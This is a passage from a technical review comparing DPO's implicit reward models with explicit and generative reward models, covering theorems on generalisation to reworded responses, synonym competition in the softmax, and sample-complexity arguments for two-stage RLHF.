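Suppose a prompt has four possible one-token answers. "Yes" is the preferred answer in the training pair, "No" is the rejected one, and "Sure" and "Nope" do not appear in training. The loss depends on $\log\pi(\text{Yes}) - \log\pi(\text{No})$. Both log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels, so the gradient changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". A small step raises the logit of "Yes" by some amount and lowers that of "No" by the same amount. If we call that amount one unit, the results are:

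| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (preferred) | 0.5 | +1 | +0.7 |
| No (rejected) | 0.2 | −1 | −1.3 |
| Sure (unseen) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Nope (unseen) | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |

The normalising term rises by $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ units, and every log-probability falls by that amount. The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" therefore change by the same amount throughout training. Their implicit rewards both start at zero, because the policy starts as the reference policy, and they stay equal, so the model can never rank one response above the other.

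An explicit reward model can do better because it computes its representation after reading the answer. Suppose the representations of "Yes", "No", "Sure" and "Nope" are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The difference between the first two is (2, 0), so the step raises the reward of "Sure" by $1.6\,\eta g$ and lowers that of "Nope" by the same amount. The implicit model uses only the representation of the prompt, which is the same for all four answers. Pre-training may well have given "Sure" and "Yes" similar rows in $U$, but the step changes each row separately, regardless of their similarity.

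### Theorem 2 and its assumptions

Theorem 2 extends this example to many prompts and training pairs. It assumes that the network below the last layer is frozen, that every training response is one token long, and that both kinds of reward model can rank all the training pairs correctly. Training uses plain gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the reference policy is the model before training. The test responses are single tokens that never appear as responses in the training data.

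Under these conditions, both models drive the training loss to zero in the limit. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% at every step, because gradient descent never touches the rows of the unseen tokens. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least those test pairs that the vector $u^*$ ranks correctly, where

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle u,\, h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training pair}$$

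This is the max-margin linear separator, and gradient descent on a logistic loss converges to its direction when the data are separable. The guarantee depends on the quality of the representations. If pre-training had placed "Sure" on the same side as "No", the explicit model would rank it wrongly, which is worse than a tie.

The failure concerns new responses, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues note that Im and Li (2025) proved, under similar conditions, that an implicit reward model can generalise well to unseen prompts if the responses stay the same.

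This result depends more on freezing the network than on the other assumptions. If the prompt's representation could also change, a training step would move it in the direction $U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}}$. The logit of "Sure" would then rise relative to that of "Nope" by an amount proportional to $\langle U_{\text{Sure}} - U_{\text{Nope}},\, U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}}\rangle$, which is positive if words with similar meanings have similar rows in $U$. So in real training, an implicit reward model has a way to generalise to new words. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that unfreezing the network adds further terms, and rely on experiments to argue that these terms do not cancel the effect.

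### Why a synonym's score can fall

With longer responses, a step on a preference pair can do more harm than leaving a tie. For responses of any length, the implicit reward of a new response changes by approximately

$$\eta g \beta^2 \Big[\sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_w)\,\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y_{<k}}, h_{x, y_{w,<l}}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_l)\,\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y_{<k}}, h_{x, y_{l,<l}}\rangle\Big]$$

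Each sum compares every token of the new response with every token of a training response. The inner products measure how similar the contexts of the two tokens are, and the coefficient $\rho$ depends on the tokens themselves. For a token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in the training response, with next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ in their respective contexts,

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_t p(t)\,q(t)$$

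When the tokens are the same, $\rho$ is positive, and a similar context raises the reward, as in an explicit model. When the tokens differ, $\rho$ can be negative, and is most likely to be if each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

Suppose the preferred response is "The answer is yes" and the rejected one is "I would say no". After "The answer is", the model gives "yes", "no", "sure" and "nope" the same probabilities as before. The rejected response doesn't begin with "The answer is", so nothing cancels the normalising term. The update that raises the probability of "yes" therefore also lowers the logits of the alternatives, each in proportion to its probability. If the contexts of the two responses are otherwise unrelated, the log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.34 units, while that of "sure" falls by 0.36 and that of "nope" by 0.26.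 After this step, "The answer is sure" scores lower than "The answer is nope", although the training pair favoured agreement.

The probability of "sure" falls further than that of "nope" because it was higher to begin with, not because of what the words mean. "No" started with the same probability as "sure" and falls just as far. But good paraphrases of a preferred response tend to be probable in the same contexts, so they are at particular risk of losing probability.

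### Agreeing in different words

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts from Persona, a dataset that asks a language model whether it agrees with various statements. They wrote four agreeing answers to serve as preferred responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones to serve as rejected responses, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using 80 prompts and 50 passes. No part of the network was frozen. They then tested the models on the original answers and on new ones with the same meaning, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope". The ranking accuracies are averages over models and three random seeds:

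| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Reworded | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ made little difference. The explicit models' success closely matches the theory. The max-margin separator, computed from the representations before any preference training, correctly ranked all the reworded pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others.

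The implicit models did far worse than the 50% in Theorem 2. They almost always scored disagreement higher, so they had learned a pattern that favored the wrong answers. Competition between synonyms could cause this, but the wording of the answers suggests a simpler cause. Both reworded agreeing answers begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training answers and none of the preferred ones. Training would make "My" less probable as an opening, which would reduce the implicit reward of the reworded agreeing answers. The reworded disagreeing answers begin with "I", which opens none of the training answers.

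If so, the experiment still supports the claim that implicit reward models depend on exact words, but it is weaker evidence that raising the reward of one wording lowers the reward of its synonyms. It also used only two reworded agreeing answers and two disagreeing ones, so accuracies near 0% or 100% are less surprising than they would seem from the number of prompts.

### Rewording and translating real responses

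For the chat experiment in the previous section, Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback. They also trained both kinds of reward model, from the same six language models, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of maths problems. They trained both kinds for five passes over the data at the same learning rate, with $\beta = 0.01$ for the implicit models.

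GPT-4.1 was asked to reword the UltraFeedback test responses without changing their meaning, either by paraphrasing them with as little overlap as possible or by translating them into French or Spanish. This is called a token-level shift. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, 39 preserved the meaning. For a domain shift, the chat-trained models were tested on maths and code. For the models trained on RewardMATH, the maths questions in RewardBench served as the token-level shift, and chat and code as the domain shift.

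The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent and the average margin. The margin is the absolute difference between the two responses' scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores on that test set.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, explicit | Margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
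| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Explicit models have larger margins in every row, which can help reinforcement learning. But the margin includes wrongly ranked pairs as well as correctly ranked ones, so a model with a large margin can still be inaccurate.

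The results for individual test sets show where the averages come from:

| Test set | Explicit, chat-trained | Implicit, chat-trained | Explicit, maths-trained | Implicit, maths-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
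| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The maths-trained models provide the most striking support for the theory. Explicit and implicit models do equally well on RewardMATH, but on RewardBench's maths questions the explicit models stay near 99% while the implicit ones drop almost to chance. But different research groups built the two benchmarks, so they may differ in more than wording.

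The chat results fit less well with the idea that implicit models depend more on exact words. If they do, the gap between explicit and implicit models should widen when the words change. The gap was 10.6 points on the original responses and 10.8 on the paraphrases, but only 5.0 on the Spanish translations and 2.9 on the French ones, because the explicit models lost 9 to 11 points from translation and the implicit models only about 3.

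Razin and colleagues argue that the original test set is already close to a token-level shift, because its responses resemble the training responses in structure but use different words. That could explain why paraphrasing does not widen the gap, but not why translation, which replaces nearly every word, narrows it by more than half. Perhaps the explicit models' representations of French and Spanish were less reliable, which would hide their advantage. The implicit models also stayed well above 50% in both languages, so some of what they learned from English responses carried over. It could have carried over through changes to the network, which Theorem 2 does not cover, or through tokens the languages share, such as names and numbers.

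### How closely the models fitted the data

Both kinds of model fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, so the gap does not come from undertrained implicit models. To fit the pairs this closely, the implicit models had to change the policy a lot. An average training loss below 0.04 implies an average reward difference of at least 3.2 between preferred and rejected responses. With $\beta = 0.01$, the log-ratios must then differ by at least 320 on average, in responses of at most 512 tokens. A model could achieve this partly by memorising particular phrases. But the pattern of results was the same when Razin and colleagues varied $\beta$ and the learning rate with Llama 3.1 8B.

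The amount of data may matter more. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, explicit reward models beat implicit ones by 10.6 points here, but by an average of under 2 points when Lin and colleagues trained models on 340,000 pairs from the same source. If implicit models depend on exact words, more data would narrow the gap, because a larger training set covers more of the wordings in the test. The two experiments also differed in base models and training settings, so this comparison is only suggestive. Training both kinds of model on increasing amounts of UltraFeedback would test the effect of data size directly.

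### Other possible causes

An implicit reward model differs from an explicit one in two further ways that could explain the gap. It adds up terms computed partway through the response, before the model has processed the end, and it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested each possibility with Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback. They built an explicit model whose head takes as input the hidden representations averaged over all the response's tokens, and an implicit model with no reference policy. Each variant behaved much like the standard model of its kind.

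These controls cover one base model and one training set. Razin and colleagues also concede that intermediate representations might still do harm where the last token can reverse the meaning of a response. Neither control tests the effect of summing over tokens, which is how an implicit reward is computed. Swamy and colleagues found earlier that reference-free models ranked summaries better than DPO models, so the reference may matter more in some settings than in others.

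A third kind of reward model, the generative reward model, puts the prompt and the response into a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Like an implicit reward model, it has no scalar head and uses the language model's own output layer and softmax. But it reads the whole response before scoring it, and it uses only the probabilities of the same few output tokens each time. In the frozen-network analysis, a training step therefore affects other responses mainly through the similarity of their representations, as in an explicit model.

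In the experiments, generative reward models behaved much like explicit ones. After training on UltraFeedback, they ranked 71.4% of the original pairs correctly and 66.6% of the reworded and translated ones. After training on RewardMATH, they scored 91.8% on RewardBench's maths questions, compared with 51.5% for the implicit models. So the weakness comes from using the probability of the response's own words as the score, not from the softmax output layer itself.

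This comparison does not decide between Razin and colleagues' word-dependence account and the verification claim, because a generative reward model also judges responses without having to write them. The case against the verification claim rests on Theorem 1 and the Hamiltonian cycle experiment. Under both accounts, it matters that an implicit reward model scores a response by the probability of writing it. This is a problem under the verification claim because writing is hard, and under the word-dependence account because it ties the score to particular words.

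### Why implicit models did better on maths and code

Dependence on exact words does not explain the domain-shift results, in which the implicit models did better only on RewardBench's maths and code questions. After training on chat, they led the explicit models by 22 points on maths and by 8 on code. The two kinds tied on RewardMATH, so the advantage on maths was not general. After training on maths, the implicit models led by 14 points on code but were slightly behind on all four versions of the chat data. Both kinds scored below 50% on the chat data, so that comparison means little.

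The explicit reward models trained on chat data were 51.3% accurate on maths, close to chance, yet their average margin was 1.09, larger than on the chat data. They gave the two solutions very different scores, but those scores had almost nothing to do with which solution was right. Generative reward models were 49.7% accurate on the same questions, so the problem is not specific to the scalar head.

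On code, both kinds of model had unusually small margins, about 0.4 for the explicit models and 0.3 for the implicit ones, as one would expect if the two programs in a pair were nearly identical. A small edit would directly change a score that adds up tokens, but might barely change a single vector for the whole program. Sensitivity to exact words could therefore be an advantage on code. This would not explain the maths results, where the margins were large, and nobody appears to have tested the explanation on either code or maths. Razin and colleagues expect that other factors also affect generalisation and leave the question to future work.

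Lin and colleagues' finding that implicit models did worse on unfamiliar datasets conflicts with this less than it seems to. Those datasets did not cover maths or code, and moving from one chat dataset to another may be closer to what Razin and colleagues call a token-level shift. When Lin and colleagues did run their models on RewardBench, the implicit model trained on Arena was well ahead on the reasoning section, which consists of maths and code.

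The two groups' results are still hard to reconcile fully. The explicit model did better after a shift from Reddit posts to news articles, which changes the subject matter as well as the wording. The groups also used different amounts of data, numbers of training passes and values of $\beta$. The obvious next experiment is to train one set of models and run it on both groups' test sets.

A newer benchmark offers little support for the idea that implicit reward models have an advantage on reasoning. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter DPO model, scored 54.1 on reasoning and averaged 55.4 overall, while four explicit models of similar size scored 61.2 to 65.9 on reasoning and averaged 61.9 to 70.0 overall. As with the older leaderboards, the models had different training data, so these results cannot show that the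 type of reward model caused the difference.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead states that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift, while DPO's implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training. Explicit reward models do have this problem, because they stay fixed while the policy moves towards responses unlike those in their training data. DPO's implicit reward does stay aligned in the sense that it is computed from the policy and changes with it, but it can still rank responses wrongly, as the Persona experiment shows.

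### Proposed remedies

Several methods change how much each token counts. *Se-DPO* (2026) learns a credit for each token during DPO training, and reports that which tokens get the most credit changes a great deal during training. In one run, the fifth of tokens with the most credit early in training overlapped by only 33.6% with the top fifth at the end. If that figure is the share of tokens in common, chance alone would give 20%. The parts of a response that dominate an implicit reward may therefore depend on when training stops.

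*TD-DPO* (2026), written for conversations in autism therapy, criticises DPO for treating all tokens as equally important, which can direct its gradients at irrelevant ones. It builds preference pairs that differ in only a few key tokens and weights those tokens differently from the shared ones. Such pairs should reduce the competition between synonyms. At the point where two responses first diverge, they share the same prefix, so the normalising terms cancel and the unseen alternatives tie, as in the one-token example. But changing the weights does not by itself teach the model that "sure" means "yes".

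The same limit applies to the proposal in *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* to remove the log-softmax. In the frozen-network analysis, if the score were built from raw logits, raising the score of "yes" would no longer lower that of "sure", but a training step would affect other responses only through tokens they share with the training pair. Any further improvement would have to come from changes to the underlying network.

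*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives another reason why token-level implicit rewards can fit their training data and still generalise poorly. When the training signal is a single outcome for a whole response or conversation, dividing the credit among many tokens is noisy. The paper's method assigns rewards to whole turns of a conversation instead. More training data should reduce this noise, but not the competition between synonyms, which is built into the softmax.

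Generative reward models avoid the problem more directly, because the score no longer depends on the probability of the response's own words. They need no extra head, and one language model can still both write and judge. Zhang and colleagues (2025), who proposed the version that Razin and colleagues tested, add a loss term that trains the model to give preferred responses a high probability, so that it keeps its ability to write them. However, generative reward models lose DPO's main convenience, because raising a response's score no longer makes the model more likely to write it.

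## The argument that a simple reward narrows the search for a policy

Implicit reward models may rank responses worse because they depend on exact words, but that does not settle whether two-stage training produces better policies. Swamy and colleagues argue that it does, because of a generation-verification gap. After examining five other explanations, they propose a sixth, H6, which holds that training a reward model first reduces the set of policies the second stage has to search. If so, two-stage training should find a better policy from the same comparison data.

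### From a simple reward to a smaller search

The argument runs as follows.

1. For many tasks, the reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it. A circuit of lower depth can compute it.
2. Neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both.
3. The first stage therefore finds a simple reward, and the second stage finds a policy that is optimal for it. Taken together, the two stages choose only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards.
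4. DPO has no such restriction, so it has to choose among all the policies that the language model can represent.

The second premise takes the place of Ng and Russell's assumption that there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies.

Swamy and colleagues explain the difference between the two methods using a distinction from learning theory that they trace to Leslie Valiant (1984). A proper learner picks its answer from a class that contains the target, while an improper learner may pick from a larger class. Improper learning can save computation, because a larger class is sometimes easier to search, but it can take more examples to single out the right member. Two-stage training is proper, while DPO is improper because it also searches policies that aren't optimal for any simple reward.

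The label "proper" is slightly too strong. The reward model is also a large network, and only the tendency described in the second premise keeps it simple. The same tendency must act on DPO, which trains a network of the same kind with the same loss. More accurately, DPO favours simple policies, while two-stage training favours policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Favouring the latter is better when raters follow a simple reward whose optimal policy is complicated.

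### Learning a goal or learning every turn

In the maze that Swamy and colleagues use as an illustration, a prompt is a starting cell and a response is a route. The reward is simpler to learn than the policy, because it can be learned from a few comparisons between routes, while the policy has to specify the best direction in every cell.

Suppose all the routes in the preference data start in the eastern half of the maze. A reward model that has learned "reaches the goal without crossing a wall" can also score routes that start in the west. The data contain no turns there, so a policy trained with DPO has to extrapolate. In the second stage of RLHF, the policy can sample routes from western cells, and the reward model can score them. The policy then learns the missing turns through extra computation, without any new judgements from raters. Sampling could therefore help even though, by the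 data-processing inequality, it adds no information about preferences.

The example depends on the reward model finding the right simple rule. If every successful route in the data happened to end with a step north, the rule "ends with a step north" would fit the comparisons just as well and be at least as simple. The second stage would then train the policy to end its western routes with a step north.

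### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Let $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$ be the set of simple rewards. For each reward $r$ in it, let $\pi^*_r$ be the exact soft-optimal policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The language model may not be able to represent that policy, so define the restricted set of policies by taking the nearest one it can represent:

$$\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}) = \Big\{ \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_r) \;:\; r \in \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}} \Big\}$$

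Theorem 3.1 states that, under certain conditions, two procedures give the same policy. The first finds the reward in $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$ that best fits the comparisons, then finds that reward's soft-optimal policy. The second fits a policy directly, as DPO without a reference policy does, but considers only policies in $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}})$.

If the language model can represent $\pi^*_r$ exactly, then $\log \pi^*_r(y \mid x) = r(x,y) - \log Z(x)$. Because $\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, it cancels when they are compared, which is also what makes DPO possible. The reward and its policy therefore predict the same preferences and fit the data equally well, so the best simple reward corresponds to the best policy in the restricted set.

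The first version of the paper has two conditions. The language model must be able to represent the soft-optimal policy for the fitted reward, and the log-probabilities of the best restricted policy must form a member of $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$. The second condition is awkward because those log-probabilities include $\log Z(x)$, which involves a sum over all possible responses and need not be simple. In the version submitted to ICLR, Swamy and colleagues instead require that the language model can represent the soft-optimal policy for every reward in $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$.

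The theorem is weaker than the hypothesis. It shows what two-stage training computes if the first stage stays within a set of rewards $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$, but that set can be any subset of the rewards, including one that contains only very complicated ones. The claims that the set is small and that it contains a good reward are separate premises. The theorem also doesn't address how many comparisons either procedure needs.

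The theorem also assumes that the language model can represent the exact soft-optimal policy for the reward, which is least plausible where the gap between generation and verification is widest. A small network may be able to check a Hamiltonian cycle, but the exact soft-optimal policy for that reward would have to find cycles in any graph, and there is no known fast method for doing that. If the language model cannot represent that policy, the theorem does not apply. Two-stage training may still have an advantage in that case, but a different argument is needed to show it.

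### Why one direction is harder than the other

Every reward has a soft-optimal policy, and DPO's derivation recovers the reward from that policy, up to a constant for each prompt. The obvious objection to the argument is that if the two are interchangeable, it is unclear how one could be harder to learn than the other.

Swamy and colleagues reply that converting a reward into a policy takes much more work than converting a policy into a reward. A language model chooses one token at a time, so it has to judge each token by what may follow it. A function that does this is called a Q-function. For the soft-optimal policy without a reference, the Q-value of adding token $a$ to the text $s$ is

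$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

and the policy's probability for that token is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

The second formula is a softmax, so the logits of a soft-optimal policy are its Q-values plus a shift that is the same for every token at a given point in the text.

Suppose a left turn at a junction in a maze leads to eight possible routes, one of which reaches the goal, and a right turn leads to eight others, three of which do. The reward is $\ln 10$ for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so $e^r$ is 10 or 1. Summing $e^r$ over the routes gives $10 + 7 = 17$ for the left turn and $30 + 5 = 35$ for the right. The Q-values are therefore $\ln 17$ and $\ln 35$, and the policy turns left with probability 17/52, about 33%. Computing the reward of a finished route only requires checking whether it reaches the goal, while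 setting the logits at the junction requires the number of successful routes on each side. If someone walls off a distant passage, the reward changes only for routes that use the passage, but the Q-values can change at every junction that leads to it.

Converting a policy to its Q-function takes only a logarithm, and converting back takes only an exponential. Adding up a policy's log-probabilities over a response gives the reward, up to a constant. But going from a reward to a policy requires summing over all continuations, or approximating that sum by reinforcement learning. DPO adjusts the logits directly, so it learns the Q-function, and Swamy and colleagues argue that it therefore still faces the difficulty of learning to generate. If responses have only one token, there are no continuations to sum over, so the reward and the Q-function are the same.

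A reference policy complicates the target further. Shi and colleagues write the corresponding function for DPO as

$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q^*(s \mid x, y_{\le t})/\beta\big)\Big]$$

for every token before the last, and as the reward itself for the last token. Each value is an average over what the reference policy would write next. Two developers with the same reward but different reference policies would therefore be asking DPO to learn different functions.

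The policy in Razin and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 judges perfectly without writing well, but its logits still depend on all the continuations. The theorem therefore shows that an implicit reward model need not generate well, but leaves open whether it has to compute something complicated.

The Q-function argument, however, is about computation. A function can take a lot of computation and still be easy to identify from data, so the conclusion that DPO needs more comparisons also depends on the assumption that networks need more examples to learn functions that take more computation.

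### Bounds that count dimensions

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) makes the claim about data precise in a simplified setting by giving the reward and the policy different numbers of adjustable parameters. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features of the prompt and response, and the policy's logits are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. The paper bounds how far each method, given $n$ comparisons, falls short of the highest achievable expected reward.

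| | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Error from limited data | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $d_P/(\beta n)$ |
| Added error if the features cannot express the true reward | a constant | a term that shrinks with β |

These rates omit constants, logarithms and factors for how well the data cover the features. Both methods also lose some reward by staying close to the reference policy, and this loss grows with $\beta$. RLHF can avoid this loss by setting $\beta$ to zero in the second stage, but DPO cannot, because its error from limited data grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. DPO does best with a $\beta$ of about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its error about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ as well.

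After this tuning, the two rates differ only in the number of dimensions, so they are the same if the reward and the policy have equally many. If the reward has 100 dimensions and the policy has 10,000, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

With a fixed $\beta$, the amount of data determines which method has the smaller data error. For $d_R = d_P = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the two errors are equal at 10,000 comparisons. RLHF's error is smaller below that number, and DPO's is smaller above it. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better when there are fewer comparisons than dimensions, which they say is usual for language models. But their bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is large enough, so it may not apply in that case.

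The numbers cannot be applied to language models. If every weight in the largest model used by Swamy and colleagues counted as a dimension, $\sqrt{d/n}$ would be $\sqrt{6.9\text{ billion}/92{,}900}$, or about 270. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 270 is uninformative. A useful bound would require a much smaller effective number of dimensions, which nobody has measured for a reward model or a policy.

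Nika and colleagues concede that the two dimensions may be similar when the whole response is treated as a single choice. They therefore extend the bounds to tasks with many successive choices, where each choice fully determines the next state, as adding a token does. They remark that a simple reward in such tasks typically requires a policy with many parameters, because the policy has to represent the value of what comes later. This is the same intuition as in the maze. But the bounds take both dimensions as given, so they show what follows if the policy needs more parameters, but not that it does. When the reward model and the policy start from the same checkpoint, as in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, they have nearly the same number of parameters, so H6 has to rely on training's tendency to find simple functions.

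### When the ideal reward or policy is out of reach

Shi and colleagues first assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. They ask which method does better if the reward model cannot represent the true reward or the language model cannot represent the ideal policy. They judge a policy by its expected true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

| Can represent the true reward? | Can represent the ideal policy? | Result |
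|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and the classes match | Equal |
| No | No, and one class contains the other | Either can be better |

The second row covers the case where Theorem 3.1 fails, in which the reward is easy to represent but its optimal policy is not. The third row is consistent with the constant error that Nika and colleagues found for RLHF when the features cannot express the true reward.

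To see how RLHF can win with unlimited data, take the earlier example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are $2\ln 3$, $\ln 3$ and 0. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$, so the ideal policy gives the responses probabilities of 69%, 23% and 8%. Suppose the language model can represent only two policies, neither of them ideal:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Average DPO loss over the three pairs | True reward minus penalty |
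|---|---|---|
| 74%, 25%, 1% | 0.62 | 1.42 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.55 | 1.36 |

RLHF learns the true reward and then picks the policy in the first row because it has the higher value, while DPO picks the one in the second row because it has the lower loss. The first policy has a high loss because it implies that B beats C 96% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. That mistake hardly matters in use, since the policy writes C only once in a hundred responses, but DPO gives it full weight because this pair appears in the data as often as the others. When every available policy has some error, the second stage of RLHF picks the one whose errors reduce the reward least, whereas DPO picks the one whose errors least reduce the likelihood of the preference data.

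This mechanism doesn't depend on one method needing fewer examples than the other, so it could give two-stage training an advantage even if H6 were wrong about data.

Shi and colleagues also find that online DPO cannot always close the gap when only the policy class is too small, even with a sampling scheme designed for the purpose. When the policy and reward classes are both too small and match each other, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. However, their analysis takes the labels for new pairs from the true preferences, while Swamy and colleagues' experiments take them from a reward model trained on the original data. The theoretical advantage of online DPO may therefore come from information that Swamy and colleagues' version does not have.

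Only experiments can show which row of the table describes real language models. Shi and colleagues expect the policy class to fall short more often than the reward class, because a policy has to represent $q^*$ for every partial response, while a reward model only has to score complete ones. They tested the rows on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better than DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and worse when they weakened the reward model by training only its head and last block. But in the test with the weakened policy, RLHF optimised against the true reward itself, which developers don't have when they work from comparisons.

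### A sparse reward with a dense policy

To show a difference in the amount of data, Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the policy and the reward have the same number of parameters and both can represent the right answer. A response consists of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and each token's context has $d$ features, written $\psi$. The true reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\, w^\top \psi(a) + \beta\, \psi_1(a,b)$$

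The vector $w$ is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. The second term uses a single feature of the whole response.

A reward model only has to find the $k$ features of the first token that matter. A policy has to choose $a$ before $b$ exists, so its logit for $a$ must also reflect how good the likely endings are:

$$w^\top \psi(a) + \log \sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid a)\, e^{\psi_1(a,b)}$$

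The second part can depend on all $d$ features of $a$, so in the construction the policy's weights for the first token are dense, although the reward's weights are sparse. A first token that neither raises nor lowers the reward directly may still be a good or bad way to begin.

Theorem 10 measures the average squared error in the predicted reward differences on the training pairs. For a reward model trained with a penalty that favours sparse weights, the error is at most of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. For DPO, it is at least of order $d/n$. With $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 10$ and all constants set to one, the rates are:

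| Comparisons | Reward model, at most | DPO, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0096 | 0.010 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |

In this example, the theorem guarantees that the reward model has an advantage up to about a million comparisons. Beyond that, the reward model's upper bound is higher than DPO's lower bound, so either method could be ahead. The guarantee for the trained policies is weaker. RLHF's loss in value is at most of order $(k \log d/n)^{1/4}$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the geometry of the data. If those factors were also one, the guaranteed advantage would end at about 50,000 comparisons.

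This is the closest thing to a proof of H6, since the advantage comes from a reward simpler than its policy. But it shows only that such a task exists. Choosing sparse weights for the policy instead would generally make the reward's weights dense and give DPO the advantage. Shi and colleagues prefer their version because they believe real rewards are often simple or sparse, which is also the first premise of H6.

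The models in the construction also differ from the ones developers use. An ordinary explicit reward model applies one head to the representation of the finished response, but the one here has separate weights for each position and sums the scores of every partial response. An ordinary language model computes a token's logit from the text before it and a row of weights for that token, whereas the one here uses features that already include the token. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both differences, which they introduced to make the two models comparable. The theorem also gives both methods the correct weights for the second token, and developers do not normally train reward models with a sparsity penalty.

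In this result, the reward model has an advantage only when the policy has to choose its tokens one at a time. As Shi and colleagues point out, if a single linear function scores the whole response and the policy uses the same features, the reward model and the policy have the same best weights, and neither needs more data than the other. That agrees with the bounds of Nika and colleagues for equal dimensions and a well-chosen $\beta$.

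Shi and colleagues also trained explicit and implicit reward models on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, starting from the same GPT-2 model. The explicit models did better than the implicit ones as the data became scarcer, whether the labels recorded which response was safer or which was better overall. This fits their theorem, but it fits Razin and colleagues' explanation just as well, because a smaller dataset covers fewer of the wordings in the test.

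### How well the premises hold up

No one has directly measured whether a reward for summaries is simpler than its optimal policy. Swamy and colleagues define simplicity by circuit depth, but they leave measuring the circuits inside trained models to future research. Depth is also an awkward measure, because the distinction between P and NP concerns circuit size, and any function of $n$ bits has a circuit whose depth grows only in proportion to $n$ if the circuit can be exponentially large.

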